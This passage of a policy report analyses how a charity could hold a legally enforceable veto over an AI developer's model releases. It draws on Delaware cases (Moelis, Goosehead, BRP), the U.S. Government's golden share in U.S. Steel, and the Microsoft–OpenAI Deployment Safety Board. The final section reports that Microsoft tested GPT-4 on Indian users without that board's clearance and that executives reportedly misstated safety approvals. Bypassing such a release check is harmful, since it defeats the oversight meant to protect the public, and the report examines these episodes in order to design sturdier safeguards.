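- any preferred stock, and other new shares carrying at least 3% of the votes;
- the annual budget, the business plan and dividends;
- material contracts and lawsuits;
- the appointment or removal of senior officers;
- mergers, liquidation and changes to the charter or bylaws;
- the bank's name and its financial year.

This list went much further into daily management than the NVCA charter does, and it applied earlier in the process. The startup's directors may vote for a sale before they ask the funds, but the bank's directors could not approve a listed action until Moelis had agreed to it.

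Moelis could also choose a majority of the directors and put his choices on the board's committees. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), he held 96.8% of the votes. With that many votes he could probably have put the same vetoes in the charter, but the bank put them in a contract instead.

### Why the vetoes fell in 2024

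A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, bought shares in the bank in November 2014 and sued in March 2023. The fund argued that much of the agreement violated section 141(a) and had never been valid; it did not challenge any particular refusal by Moelis. Laster, the judge in *Basho*, ruled on 23 February 2024.

Laster first had to decide whether section 141(a) applied to this contract at all. Companies often sign contracts that limit what they can do. For example, a bank might lend a company money on condition that it borrow no more without the bank's consent. In signing, the board uses the company's power to deal with outsiders, whereas section 141(a) concerns who inside the company decides how to use its powers. Laster held that the Moelis agreement was an internal arrangement, so the section applied. He added that the section also applies to an external contract that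 tries to impose an internal restriction, so giving the agreement a different title would not have exempted it.

He then applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 Delaware case. Under that test, an agreement fails if it removes the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters "in a very substantial way", or if it substantially limits their freedom to decide management policy. Laster considered the 18 vetoes together and concluded that "the Board is not really a board", because the directors could manage the bank only as far as Moelis let them. He did not decide whether a shorter list would have passed, and a single veto over a few defined model launches might have.

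The judge also struck down the terms that required the board to recommend Moelis' candidates to shareholders, fill vacancies with Moelis' choices, have no more than eleven seats and put his directors on committees. According to Justia's summary of *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Moelis kept the right to name a number of candidates. The bank still had to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected. Directors could comply with those terms without recommending someone they thought unsuitable.

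Most of the invalid terms would have been lawful in the charter, because section 141(a) makes an exception for limits that appear there. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis, holding claims regarding stockholder agreement are time-barred* (2026) notes that Laster recognised this. But he also warned that some restrictions on a board might be invalid even in a charter.

The same words can be valid in a charter and invalid in a contract. One reason to treat them differently is that a board can sign a contract by itself but, once the company has shareholders, needs their vote to change the charter. Anyone can also get a copy of a charter from the state. The bank had disclosed its agreement with Moelis, so buyers of its shares could have read it, but they had no vote on it.

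Founders and private equity firms often keep such rights after a company goes public, and the bank could cite that practice in reply. Laster knew this, and Cadwalader's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* quotes his answer: "When market practice meets a statute, the statute prevails."

### What section 122(18) allows

The legislature then changed the statute. Section 122 lists the powers of a Delaware corporation, and its new paragraph (18), in force from 1 August 2024, lets a company sign agreements like Moelis' despite section 141(a). The amendment did not apply to lawsuits already under way.

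The company must make the contract with a current or prospective stockholder, or with a beneficial owner (someone who has the benefit of shares registered in another name). The paragraph sets no minimum holding, so one share is enough. The company may promise not to take named actions, or to take them only with the approval of one or more named persons. It may also promise that the company or its board will take certain actions.

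The agreement can require approval from someone other than the stockholder who signs it. A venture fund could therefore sign an agreement requiring the developer to get a charity's approval for certain launches, even if the charity owns no shares. The charity would want the agreement to let it sue in its own name, because otherwise it would depend on the fund to enforce a veto that might cost the fund money.

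A contract also needs consideration, meaning each side gives something in return for the other's promise. The board decides the minimum the company must receive. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, stockholders may provide consideration by taking an action or refraining from one. For example, a charity might promise not to sell its share to a rival developer.

Courts still won't enforce a company's promise if it conflicts with the company's charter or would be illegal if it appeared there. Directors also keep their fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign a contract, so shareholders could sue them for giving a friend a veto in return for personal favours.

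### The arguments over the new law

Supporters argued that business needed certainty. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that Laster's ruling had cast doubt on thousands of stockholder agreements. Investors had paid for their shares assuming these agreements were binding. A company with an invalid agreement could have put the same terms in its charter, but its board and shareholders might have refused once they realised the investor had lost its veto.

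The bank also claimed that its agreement had always been lawful, citing the legislature's quick response as support in a brief described in Bloomberg Law's *Moelis Claims Invalidated Pact Was Always Legal in Delaware Law* (2025). That response fits at least as well with the view that the agreement had been unlawful. The new paragraph applies "notwithstanding" section 141(a), and the legislature would hardly have needed that word if such agreements had never conflicted with that section.

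The main argument against the law is that a board can now give away much of its authority without asking the shareholders, and that later boards are bound by its decision. *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on DealLawyers.com, calls the amendments "significant & controversial".

The facts of *Goosehead* show what worries the critics. The insurance company's founders took it public in 2018 and kept vetoes over mergers, new lines of business and the hiring of senior officers. They could also nominate candidates for a majority of the board seats. These rights lasted as long as they and the other original owners held 10% of the common stock. The owners sold shares until they lost their voting majority, but kept control under the agreement. In September 2022 the company appointed the founders' thirty-year-old son as chief financial officer. Its share price fell more than 21% in a day, erasing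 over $243 million in value.

The example is limited evidence. The original owners had a majority of the votes just after the company went public, so they could have put the same rights in the charter before outsiders bought in. The vetoes alone also did not cause the appointment, since a veto only lets its holder refuse. But *Goosehead* shows how a contract can preserve an investor's power after the investor has taken most of its money out of the company.

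A safety-minded holder would want its veto to last in this way, because a release veto would be of little use if a new board could cancel it as soon as it became inconvenient. But the critics' objection still applies, since shareholders who never voted for the veto would bear the cost of a delayed launch. A developer could answer the objection by asking shareholders to vote on the agreement, though section 122(18) does not require a vote.

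### Why the pension fund sued too late

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling on the bank's agreement. The court decided the case on laches, a defence against a plaintiff who delays unreasonably and so harms the other side. Laches can defeat a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one. Laster had held that the terms were void if they violated section 141(a), so the fund's delay did not matter.

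The Supreme Court disagreed about what makes an act void. It asked whether the bank could have lawfully achieved the same result, even if it had chosen the wrong means. Because the bank could have put every challenged term in its charter, the terms were at most voidable, and the bank could rely on the fund's delay as a defense.

*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss) explains that the fund sued nine years after the bank disclosed the agreement and six years after the comparable statutory time limit had expired. The fund had no good explanation for the delay. It argued that the agreement broke the law again every day it remained in force, but the justices answered that the alleged wrong was the signing, a single act with lasting effects. They did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a).

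The new test makes a holder's veto less vulnerable to mistakes made in creating it. In the early 1990s the Delaware Supreme Court decided two cases about STAAR Surgical, whose chief executive had guaranteed the company's debts in return for preferred stock with extra votes. Two years later he used those votes to replace the board. Although he had kept his side of the bargain, the court held the stock void because the company had not followed the required steps. Laster thinks both cases would be decided differently today, because STAAR could have created the same stock properly. If an AI developer made a similar mistake when it issued a veto share to a charity, the charity could now ask a court to excuse or repair the mistake.

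But the same reasoning may weaken the sentence in the NVCA charter that makes an act without consent void. A company that sells itself without the funds' consent might argue that the sale is only voidable, because it could have sold itself lawfully with that consent. However, the Supreme Court repeated an older statement that void acts include those a charter specifically prohibits. That statement is hard to reconcile with the reasoning, so a holder is safer suing promptly than relying on the word "void".

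Laster also read the ruling to imply that a court should consider each veto in a charter separately and not strike down a list because of its total effect. On his reading, a charter can include very detailed vetoes and vetoes that apply before the board has acted. He found no sign of a core of board authority that a charter cannot limit. The Supreme Court also did not adopt the fund's argument that anyone who takes over part of the board's authority must take on the directors' fiduciary duties.

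This is encouraging for a release veto. If a charter can require a founder's consent to the annual budget, it can presumably require a charity's consent to the release of a dangerous model. But the conclusions about charters are one trial judge's inferences from an opinion about a lawsuit filed too late. He drew them while approving a settlement that both sides supported, and the Supreme Court could still narrow them.

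### A veto that nobody had used

In *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner*, decided on 7 May 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether a shareholder could avoid the time limit for suing by challenging the use of a veto instead of its existence. When BRP, an insurance broker, went public in October 2019, its earlier owners kept vetoes over the choice of senior officers, charter amendments and certain large transactions. Ruby Wagner, a shareholder, sued more than three years later.

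Wagner accepted that after *Moelis* it was too late for a facial challenge, in which a plaintiff claims that a clause can never operate lawfully. She said she had also brought an as-applied challenge, in which the judge looks at who used the right, when and how. The justices found no allegation in her complaint that anyone had ever exercised a veto. If she meant that signing the agreement was itself a use of the veto, that claim was also too late.

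The order does not decide what happens when a holder refuses consent. Suppose a charity gets a contractual release veto in 2027 and first uses it in 2033. A shareholder would probably be too late to attack the contract as a whole, but could argue that the refusal was a new act and that the time limit for challenging it started then. The charity would then have to defend that particular refusal, so it should keep the test results and a record of its reasons.

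Lawsuits also led both insurance companies to weaken their investors' vetoes, although neither plaintiff won a final ruling that the vetoes were invalid. After Wagner sued, BRP and the majority holder of the original ownership interests agreed that BRP could act without the required consent if its independent directors decided unanimously and in good faith that this was best for the company and its stockholders. Goosehead's settlement let its board act without consent if the directors reasonably determined that their fiduciary duties required it. Before doing so, the board normally had to give the holders notice and a chance to speak.

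Lawyers call Goosehead's exception a "fiduciary out". It makes sense where a founder might use a veto selfishly, but it would be dangerous in a release clause. The directors of an ordinary company might decide that their duty to shareholders required them to launch before a rival, and the charity would then have to persuade a court that they were being unreasonable. Laster noted that the Goosehead holders could bring such a case, but by the time a charity won one, the model might already be public.

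Even before the settlement, Goosehead's clause on new lines of business exempted "natural extensions" of the existing business. Almost any new model is a natural extension of an AI developer's business, so a veto copied from this clause would probably never apply to a model release.

### Where to put a release veto

Suppose a charity and an AI developer agree that certain launches will need the charity's consent. The developer could put the veto in its charter by creating a class of stock with only one share and issuing that share to the charity. U.S. Steel's charter gives the American government a golden share of this kind, and Anthropic's charter also has a special class, called Class T stock. The charity and the developer could instead sign a stockholder agreement under section 122(18), or put the veto in an ordinary commercial contract, such as a grant agreement.

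| | Charter class of one share | Stockholder agreement | Commercial contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Strongest, because section 141(a) permits limits in the charter | Good, within the limits of section 122(18) | Uncertain if its real purpose is to control the board |
| Publicity | Anyone can get a copy | Can stay private unless disclosure rules apply | Can stay private unless disclosure rules apply |
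| Amendment | Board and shareholder votes, plus the charity's consent if the charter requires it | Needs every party's consent unless it provides otherwise | Needs every party's consent unless it provides otherwise |
| Must the charity own stock? | Yes, one share | No, but a current or prospective stockholder or beneficial owner must sign | No |

The charter's main weakness is that a company can always amend it. Delaware lawyers advise that a clause making part of a charter permanent would be invalid. But the charter can require the charity's separate vote on any change to the charity's rights, including a change by merger or conversion. Those rights would then be nearly permanent, although the state could still change the law governing charters.

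The charter could also require the charity's consent without giving it a share. Section 141(a) lets a charter assign the board's powers to other people and does not require them to be stockholders. But the charity would then have no class vote to stop the shareholders from deleting its veto, so it is better off with the share.

A stockholder agreement is harder to amend, since the charity can refuse to sign a change. But the charter overrides a conflicting agreement made under section 122(18), so the developer's board and shareholders might later amend the charter to contradict the veto. The charity should therefore also get a veto over charter amendments that would affect its rights.

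A commercial contract suits a charity that does not want to own any part of an AI company. Suppose the charity gives the developer $50 million for safety research, on condition that the developer get the charity's consent before releasing any model that fails an agreed test. This looks like a real exchange with an outsider. If the charity paid $1 and the contract contained only the veto, a court might treat it as a disguised internal restriction and apply section 141(a). Even then, one narrow veto might pass the *Abercrombie* test. If the veto failed that test, it would be voidable, and a shareholder would have to sue within a period that the figures in *Moelis* imply is about three years, though judges can adjust it.

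The charity could avoid most of this doubt by buying one share and signing as a stockholder. The strongest protection would be to put the veto itself in the charter and use a contract for details that the developer wants to keep private, such as how it delivers test results. Investors should be able to see that someone can block a launch, but they don't need to see the tests for biological weapons.

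### What a public benefit corporation's duties add

The developer may be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it intends to produce. Delaware's statute requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

This makes it easier for directors to respect a safety veto. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, they can consider the danger to outsiders for its own sake, so they have less reason to claim that their duties force them to override the charity's veto. They could also refuse to launch the model even if no one held a veto.

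But the duties do not replace a consent right, because the directors may give weight to shareholders' profits and decide to launch. The statute protects their decision if they are informed and free of conflicts, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders, not the people a model might harm, can sue over the balance the directors strike, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A charity with a single share would normally fall far short. It could still sue to enforce its own veto, because the veto would come from the charter or the contract and not from the directors' duty to balance.

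## The U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel

The U.S. government owns one share in U.S. Steel. The share gives it no financial stake in the company, but the company's charter requires government consent for ten kinds of action. A charity with a veto over an AI company's model releases would similarly own almost none of the company, would not profit from refusing consent, and would depend on a written list for its power. U.S. Steel's list was tested less than three months after the government got its share, when the company planned to stop work at an Illinois steel plant, then dropped the plan after a call from the Commerce Secretary.

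A share like this is called a golden share. According to Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, governments that sold state-owned companies to private investors sometimes kept one so they could still block certain decisions. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) gives examples from Britain, Brazil and China, in fields such as defence and aviation. The Chinese government also holds golden shares in technology companies. TikTok has suggested that the one linked to its parent company, ByteDance, applies only to the subsidiary behind Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. An AI developer could make the same argument if the veto holder's share were in a different company in its corporate group from the one releasing the model.

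### How the government got its share

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel, about 40% above the market price, and U.S. Steel's shareholders approved the sale the following April. The United Steelworkers union, President Biden and both main candidates to succeed him opposed the sale.

Because the buyer was foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, could review the sale for risks to national security. According to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, the committee found a risk but could not agree on how to reduce it. Biden blocked the sale in January 2025, and President Trump ordered a new review in April.

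On 13 June, Trump changed Biden's order. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* kept the sale prohibited unless the companies signed a national security agreement with the government and continued to comply with it. They signed, and the sale closed on 18 June for more than $14 billion. According to Cooley, Carone and Liu's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, this appears to be the first time the committee has required a buyer to grant a perpetual golden share.

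The government could demand the share because it could block the sale. It would not have that bargaining power with an American AI developer that raised all its money at home, since the committee reviews only foreign investment. A charity would need some other source of bargaining power, such as a large grant or the founders' wish to be bound.

The order also gives the government an unusually strong remedy. The sale is lawful only while the companies comply with the agreement, so a serious breach could put Nippon's ownership of U.S. Steel in question. Nippon therefore has much more to lose than ION had when it ignored Fletcher's consent right.

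The agreement is confidential, but the companies described its main terms in a press release, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). Nippon must invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by the end of 2028, and U.S. citizens must hold key management posts. The charter is public but refers to the agreement in several places. For example, U.S. Steel does not need consent for any charter change contemplated by Article XII of the agreement, and outsiders cannot check which changes those are.

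### The ten listed actions

The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies the June 2025 charter as U.S. Steel's Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation. The company had adopted a sixth by November, so some of the wording may have changed.

Much like NVCA's list, this one opens by requiring written consent for the listed actions and voiding any action taken without it. It adds that such an action is "ultra vires", meaning beyond the company's powers. The table follows the June text as Techdirt reproduced it.

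| Action that needs consent | Limits and exceptions | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or waiving any part of the charter | Changes that the security agreement contemplates | None |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investments | Depends on the company receiving permits quickly | None stated |
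| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works | Temporary idling; events beyond the company's control | 18 June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | The same | 18 June 2035 |
| Failing to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions | None | None |
| Buying a significant American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None | None |
| Selling steel on the spot market for less than 85% of a published index | Applies to six-month averages | None |
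| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Loans on commercial terms; research in Japan | None |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | None | 18 June 2030 |
| Making material changes to where the company gets raw materials and steel in the United States | Changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers | None |

The charter treats the two rows on plants as one item, which makes ten.

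The price item is the easiest to check. On 25 June 2025 Platts, a price-reporting service, put hot-rolled steel coil at $865 a short ton. If the charter's index averaged that much over six months, U.S. Steel would need consent to sell below this average:

0.85 × $865 = $735.25 a ton

Anyone with the sales records could tell whether the company had crossed the threshold. A clause on AI model releases could use a similar one if a test gave each model a reliable score.

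The sourcing item is much weaker. Managers usually intend a change of supplier to benefit the company, so the exception could cover nearly every change they want to make. An AI developer could just as easily use an exemption for launches "intended to benefit users".

Several items let the government make the company keep doing something, which an ordinary investor's veto does not. If U.S. Steel needs consent to close a plant, the government can keep the plant open by refusing. The item on trade actions goes further. The company needs consent not to follow a recommendation, so the government can recommend an action and then require the company to take it by withholding consent.

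The holder of a consent right can usually block actions but not order them, and this wording offers a way around that limit. A release clause could require a charity's consent before a developer cut its safety-testing budget or declined to run a test the charity recommended. The charity could then get tests done even when no launch was planned. A developer would have good reason to keep such items few and specific.

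The share is perpetual, but the government's power to block plant closures expires. U.S. Steel can close Granite City without the government's consent after two years, and any other plant after 2035, so in effect the government can only delay closures. Fixed dates suit a promise about jobs, since a plant may become obsolete, but they would suit a veto over AI model releases less well, because later models are likely to be more capable than the ones the parties had in mind when they signed.

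### Who gives consent

While Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the security agreement. The June charter names Donald J. Trump, so the next president would have no personal veto, though the two departments would answer to that president. This contradicts a White House statement, quoted by Spotlight PA (2025), that the share belongs to "whoever the president is".

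The charter also bars some people from acting as Trump's designee. S&P Global (2025) reports that these include three named individuals and anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had called for U.S. Steel to replace its chief executive. The ban keeps the veto away from people who had their own plans for the company, but also protects the managers Ancora wanted to remove. A release clause could exclude rival AI companies and their employees in the same way.

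In the June text, the consent rights belong to the people and departments the charter names, whether or not they own the share. Shareholders can't delete those rights on their own, because the first item on the list requires consent for changes to the charter. A charity that did not want to own stock in an AI developer could ask for the same item.

The share, formally one share of Class G preferred stock, also lets the government choose one director. David Plotinsky, a lawyer who used to run the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that he understood the share to be "the hook to get the director".

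Trump filled both roles five months after the sale. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* of 20 November 2025, he designated William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, to exercise the consent rights. He appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as the Class G director. Each man keeps his role for as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

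The letter specifies whose signature U.S. Steel needs, but not when Kimmitt should refuse. It also leaves Shapiro in an awkward position, because the companies had announced an independent director and Trump chose a government employee. As a director, Shapiro would owe duties to the company and its shareholders while working for the government, which holds the veto.

### The plan to stop work at Granite City

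Granite City Works, near St. Louis, rolls slabs of steel into sheets for customers such as carmakers and builders. It once made its own steel, but U.S. Steel idled one of its two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023. After that, the plant relied on slabs made elsewhere.

In early September 2025 U.S. Steel told the plant's 800 or so workers that it would stop sending slabs there in November. It planned to concentrate the work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised not to lay anyone off or cut their pay.

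Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick heard about the plan and called U.S. Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt. Paoli cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Lutnick told Burritt he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. In a television interview, Lutnick called the idea of paying workers at a plant that did nothing "nonsense".

On 19 September the company reversed its decision, saying it would continue supplying slabs "indefinitely" and had "found a solution", which it did not describe. Three days later, the White House said the administration had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to TTNews' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025), an Associated Press story. U.S. Steel declined to discuss that claim.

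The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of Nippon's commitments, and the company replied that it was complying fully. The charter lets U.S. Steel idle a plant temporarily without consent, but a plant that keeps all its workers and has no steel to process could be described as either temporarily idle or permanently closed. The company backed down before anyone had to decide which description applied.

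### Whether the government has ever refused consent

The public record contains no formal refusal of consent over Granite City. Neither the government nor U.S. Steel has published a request for consent, a written answer or a court filing about it, and the people involved have given different accounts of what happened.

- In September 2025 the White House attributed the result to a threat to use the share.
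- In January 2026 Burritt said that Trump had not vetoed the decision, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He added that the company had since restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had risen.
- In April 2026 he said that the share had not altered the company's strategy, as Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) reports.
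- In June 2026 a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had exercised the share or influenced the company indirectly. He answered "A little bit", but went on to indicate that it had not needed to use the share. The exchange appears in CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

The Harvard Law Review article nevertheless counts Granite City as an exercise of the veto.

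These accounts can be reconciled. A company that needs consent must not act without it, so the holder can block a plan without ever issuing a refusal. Lutnick only had to make clear that consent would not come. Burritt could then truthfully deny a veto, even as the White House truthfully claimed to have stopped the plan. Burritt also conceded in January that the company would need approval to close a plant.

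It is harder to judge how much the share itself contributed. The government had other ways to hurt or help U.S. Steel, including tariffs on imported steel, which Burritt called a "game changer" for the company. A local member of Congress had also campaigned against the plan. If a charity had made the same phone call under the same clause, U.S. Steel might have asked its lawyers whether the word "idle" covered the plan before it answered.

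The government also had time to act, because it learned of the plan about two months before the slabs were due to stop, even though it had not yet appointed its director. A steel plant closes slowly and in public, so its workers can raise the alarm. A charity could not count on such a warning before a model launch.

Lutnick has described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out". He said Burritt could settle problems by calling him or having a 30-second conversation with Trump. Informal talks are quick and spare both sides a public fight, and most investors probably use their vetoes this way. But the charter requires *written* consent, and a phone call leaves shareholders, workers and courts with no record of what the holder allowed or why.

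### The case against the share

Critics object most strongly to the personal veto. Techdirt argues that security conditions normally give power to agencies with expertise and continuity, whereas U.S. Steel's charter gives it to one politician, who had also decided whether the sale could go ahead. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that direct presidential involvement was unique but might make little difference, since the agencies report to the president anyway. The president would win a disagreement with an agency, but an agency usually has staff who study a request before anyone answers it.

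The consent clause also sets no standard for refusing. Trump does not have to find a risk to national security, give reasons or reply within a fixed time. The government could therefore use a veto it obtained for national security to pursue other aims. Lutnick's explanation in June 2026 suggests that this has already happened to some extent. He said the government was there because it cared about steelworkers and the growth of American steel, which are ordinary concerns of economic policy. Keeping 800 people at work in Illinois may be good, but it is only loosely connected to national security. The trade expert Scott Lincicome, quoted in Techdirt, wrote that the American military needs very little domestic steel and gets none of it from U.S. Steel.

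Other people who deal with the company also have to allow for the veto. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*, Thomas Lenz, a lawyer who represents employers, worries that managers may come to the bargaining table without the authority to make a binding deal, because the government could veto it. For example, if the union agreed to lower base salaries in 2028 in return for a promise to modernise a plant, the company would still need the government's consent for the pay cut. Paoli reports that some analysts expect investors to start allowing for the political risk.

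### The case for it

The strongest point in the share's favour is that U.S. Steel and Nippon knew what they were accepting. The charter lists the ten actions the share covers, and the item on Granite City names the plant and gives a date. Less than three months after agreeing to that item, the company announced a plan that at least came close to breaching it, so Trump was not inventing a new power, whatever his motives.

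The golden share also mostly burdens a party that agreed to it. Critics of Delaware's new law on stockholder agreements complain that boards can subject shareholders to vetoes they never voted for. In this case, U.S. Steel's former shareholders sold their shares at a high price, and the new owner, Nippon, signed the security agreement. Nippon had little choice, since it would otherwise have lost the acquisition, but investors in many financings also accept terms they dislike to get a deal done.

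Many terms of the U.S. Steel arrangement also resemble those of earlier CFIUS agreements, which have required companies to keep operations in the United States, accept a government-approved director and guarantee supplies. Asked how unusual the arrangement was, Plotinsky told S&P Global, "probably not as much so as people think." He did not know of an earlier agreement that required a company to make capital investments.

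The Harvard Law Review article defends the lack of a fixed standard as a strength. A traditional security agreement forbids certain acts outright, even if conditions change. Under a golden share, the company can try to persuade the government to consent. If demand for steel collapsed in 2029, for example, the government could let U.S. Steel close one plant to save the others.

That argument is sound but incomplete. This flexibility depends on trusting whoever holds the veto, and the company can present a good case and still be refused because an election is approaching. A release clause could state the purpose of the veto and require the charity to give reasons for its decisions. This would keep most of the flexibility, since the charity could still consent to a launch that failed a test if the developer had found another way to make it safe.

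The article is less convincing when it compares the government and U.S. Steel to a principal and an agent who must act loyally in the principal's interest, because a list of ten consent rights does not create a general duty of loyalty. Burritt made a similar claim in January when he spoke of a "fiduciary duty to national security". A charity with a release veto should not expect a developer's managers to feel such a duty, and it would be safer to assume that they will do whatever the veto clause permits.

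The article also concludes that a court challenge to the share would probably fail. The statute makes the president's finding of a security threat unreviewable. Companies can challenge the terms of an agreement, but judges have little basis for rejecting them. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), however, a federal appeals court required the government to tell an affected company about its decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A private veto holder would have none of the government's protection from judicial review, as Basho's investor discovered.

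Even supporters do not expect golden shares to become common. Anthony Rapa, a trade lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), thinks the government will use them only in sensitive and complex cases, and the article also says they may rarely be the right solution.

### Shares in AI companies

The government's stakes in some other companies are very different from its golden share. Paoli describes an $8.9 billion stock deal that made the government the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, and another deal that made the Defense Department the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. Such stakes bring votes and a share of any gains, but they do not by themselves let the government block a plant closure or a product launch.

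In 2026 the debate about government stakes extended to AI developers. OpenAI reportedly proposed a 5% government stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders put forward a bill on the subject. People discuss such proposals mainly as ways to share AI profits with the public or to give the government more influence over the companies, and these aims need different legal rights.

Owning 5% of a developer's ordinary shares would give the government no veto and might make it less cautious. If a new model were expected to add $100 billion to the developer's value, the government would gain $5 billion from the launch and nothing from a refusal. The Class G share does not create this financial incentive.

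With a majority of the votes, the government could elect the board, and the board could stop any launch. But the government would then control the whole company, including its budget, staff and choice of customers, which is far more power than it needs to block a dangerous model. A bill could instead give the public a share of the profits and put a short list of consent rights in a separate golden share. Readers of such a bill would need to check that list to learn who can refuse a launch, because they could tell little from the size of the public's stake.

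In the summer of 2026, the government delayed or limited the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it held no share in either company. A government can use its laws, its contracts and a company's wish to stay on good terms with it, much as Lutnick could when he called Burritt.

With a golden share, the developers would still have known in advance which launches needed consent, whose signature they had to get and when the right expired, and they could have gone to court if the government tried to block something that was not on the list. Those limits give the government a reason to prefer informal pressure. A charity has no tariffs or regulators to apply that pressure with, so it would depend on the wording of its consent clause and on a court willing to enforce it.

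## Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, and OpenAI's power to halt a release

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review powerful AI models before release. The next year Microsoft reportedly tested one of those models on the public in India without the board's clearance. Since then OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that a committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release. This power is one of the closest existing equivalents to a release veto held for safety reasons.

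### What Microsoft disclosed about the board

In a statement prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review by the Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment". The latter would presumably include adding the model to a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

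Staff documented for the board how the companies had identified, measured and managed a model's risks. The evidence could include outside evaluations and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process by October 2023. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product, because a product can have safeguards that the underlying model lacks.

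The statement uses only the word "review" and never says that a launch needs the board's approval, so the board might have held a consent right or only a right to be consulted. The statement also leaves out the thresholds, the board's members, each company's votes, how ties are broken, and what one company could do if the other launched anyway. Neither company appears to have published the agreement behind the board. BioNTech redacted the tie-break from its drug collaboration contract, but outsiders can still read the contract's rule against launching without approval.

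### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge and without the joint board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, and was published on 7 April 2026.

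Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test when it happened, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Lower-level staff may have given the advice, or the leaders may have known about the proposal but not that Microsoft had carried it out.

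Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. As Madhyamam describes it, Microsoft confirmed the test but not the claim that it had bypassed the board.

Some of the people involved have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* treats the India test as one of the warning signs before OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the model did not pose a huge risk. But she worried about the precedent, because she said OpenAI needed to follow safety processes reliably before the technology became more powerful. Courthouse News reports that the jury also watched recorded testimony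 about OpenAI's safety processes from McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner.

Separately, Altman reportedly told the directors that some GPT-4 features had been approved when they had not. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley's testimony included a similar complaint, about what the legal department had supposedly said about the safety review of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. The two accounts may describe separate episodes or the same one.

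Altman defended his honesty on the witness stand (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). But the jurors were deciding Musk's claims about the charity, not whether Microsoft needed clearance in India or what Altman told his directors. The former directors had fired Altman and might judge him harshly, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the central fact of their account.

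### How the board's review failed

The table applies the seven parts of a consent right to the India test.

| Part | What is known | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A board run by both companies | Microsoft wanted the test and was also one of the reviewers |
| Document | An unpublished agreement or procedure | Outsiders could not check whether Microsoft had broken a rule |
| Named action | First release or downstream deployment | Microsoft could argue that a limited test was neither |
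| Trigger | Capability thresholds | The companies could disagree about whether a model had crossed one |
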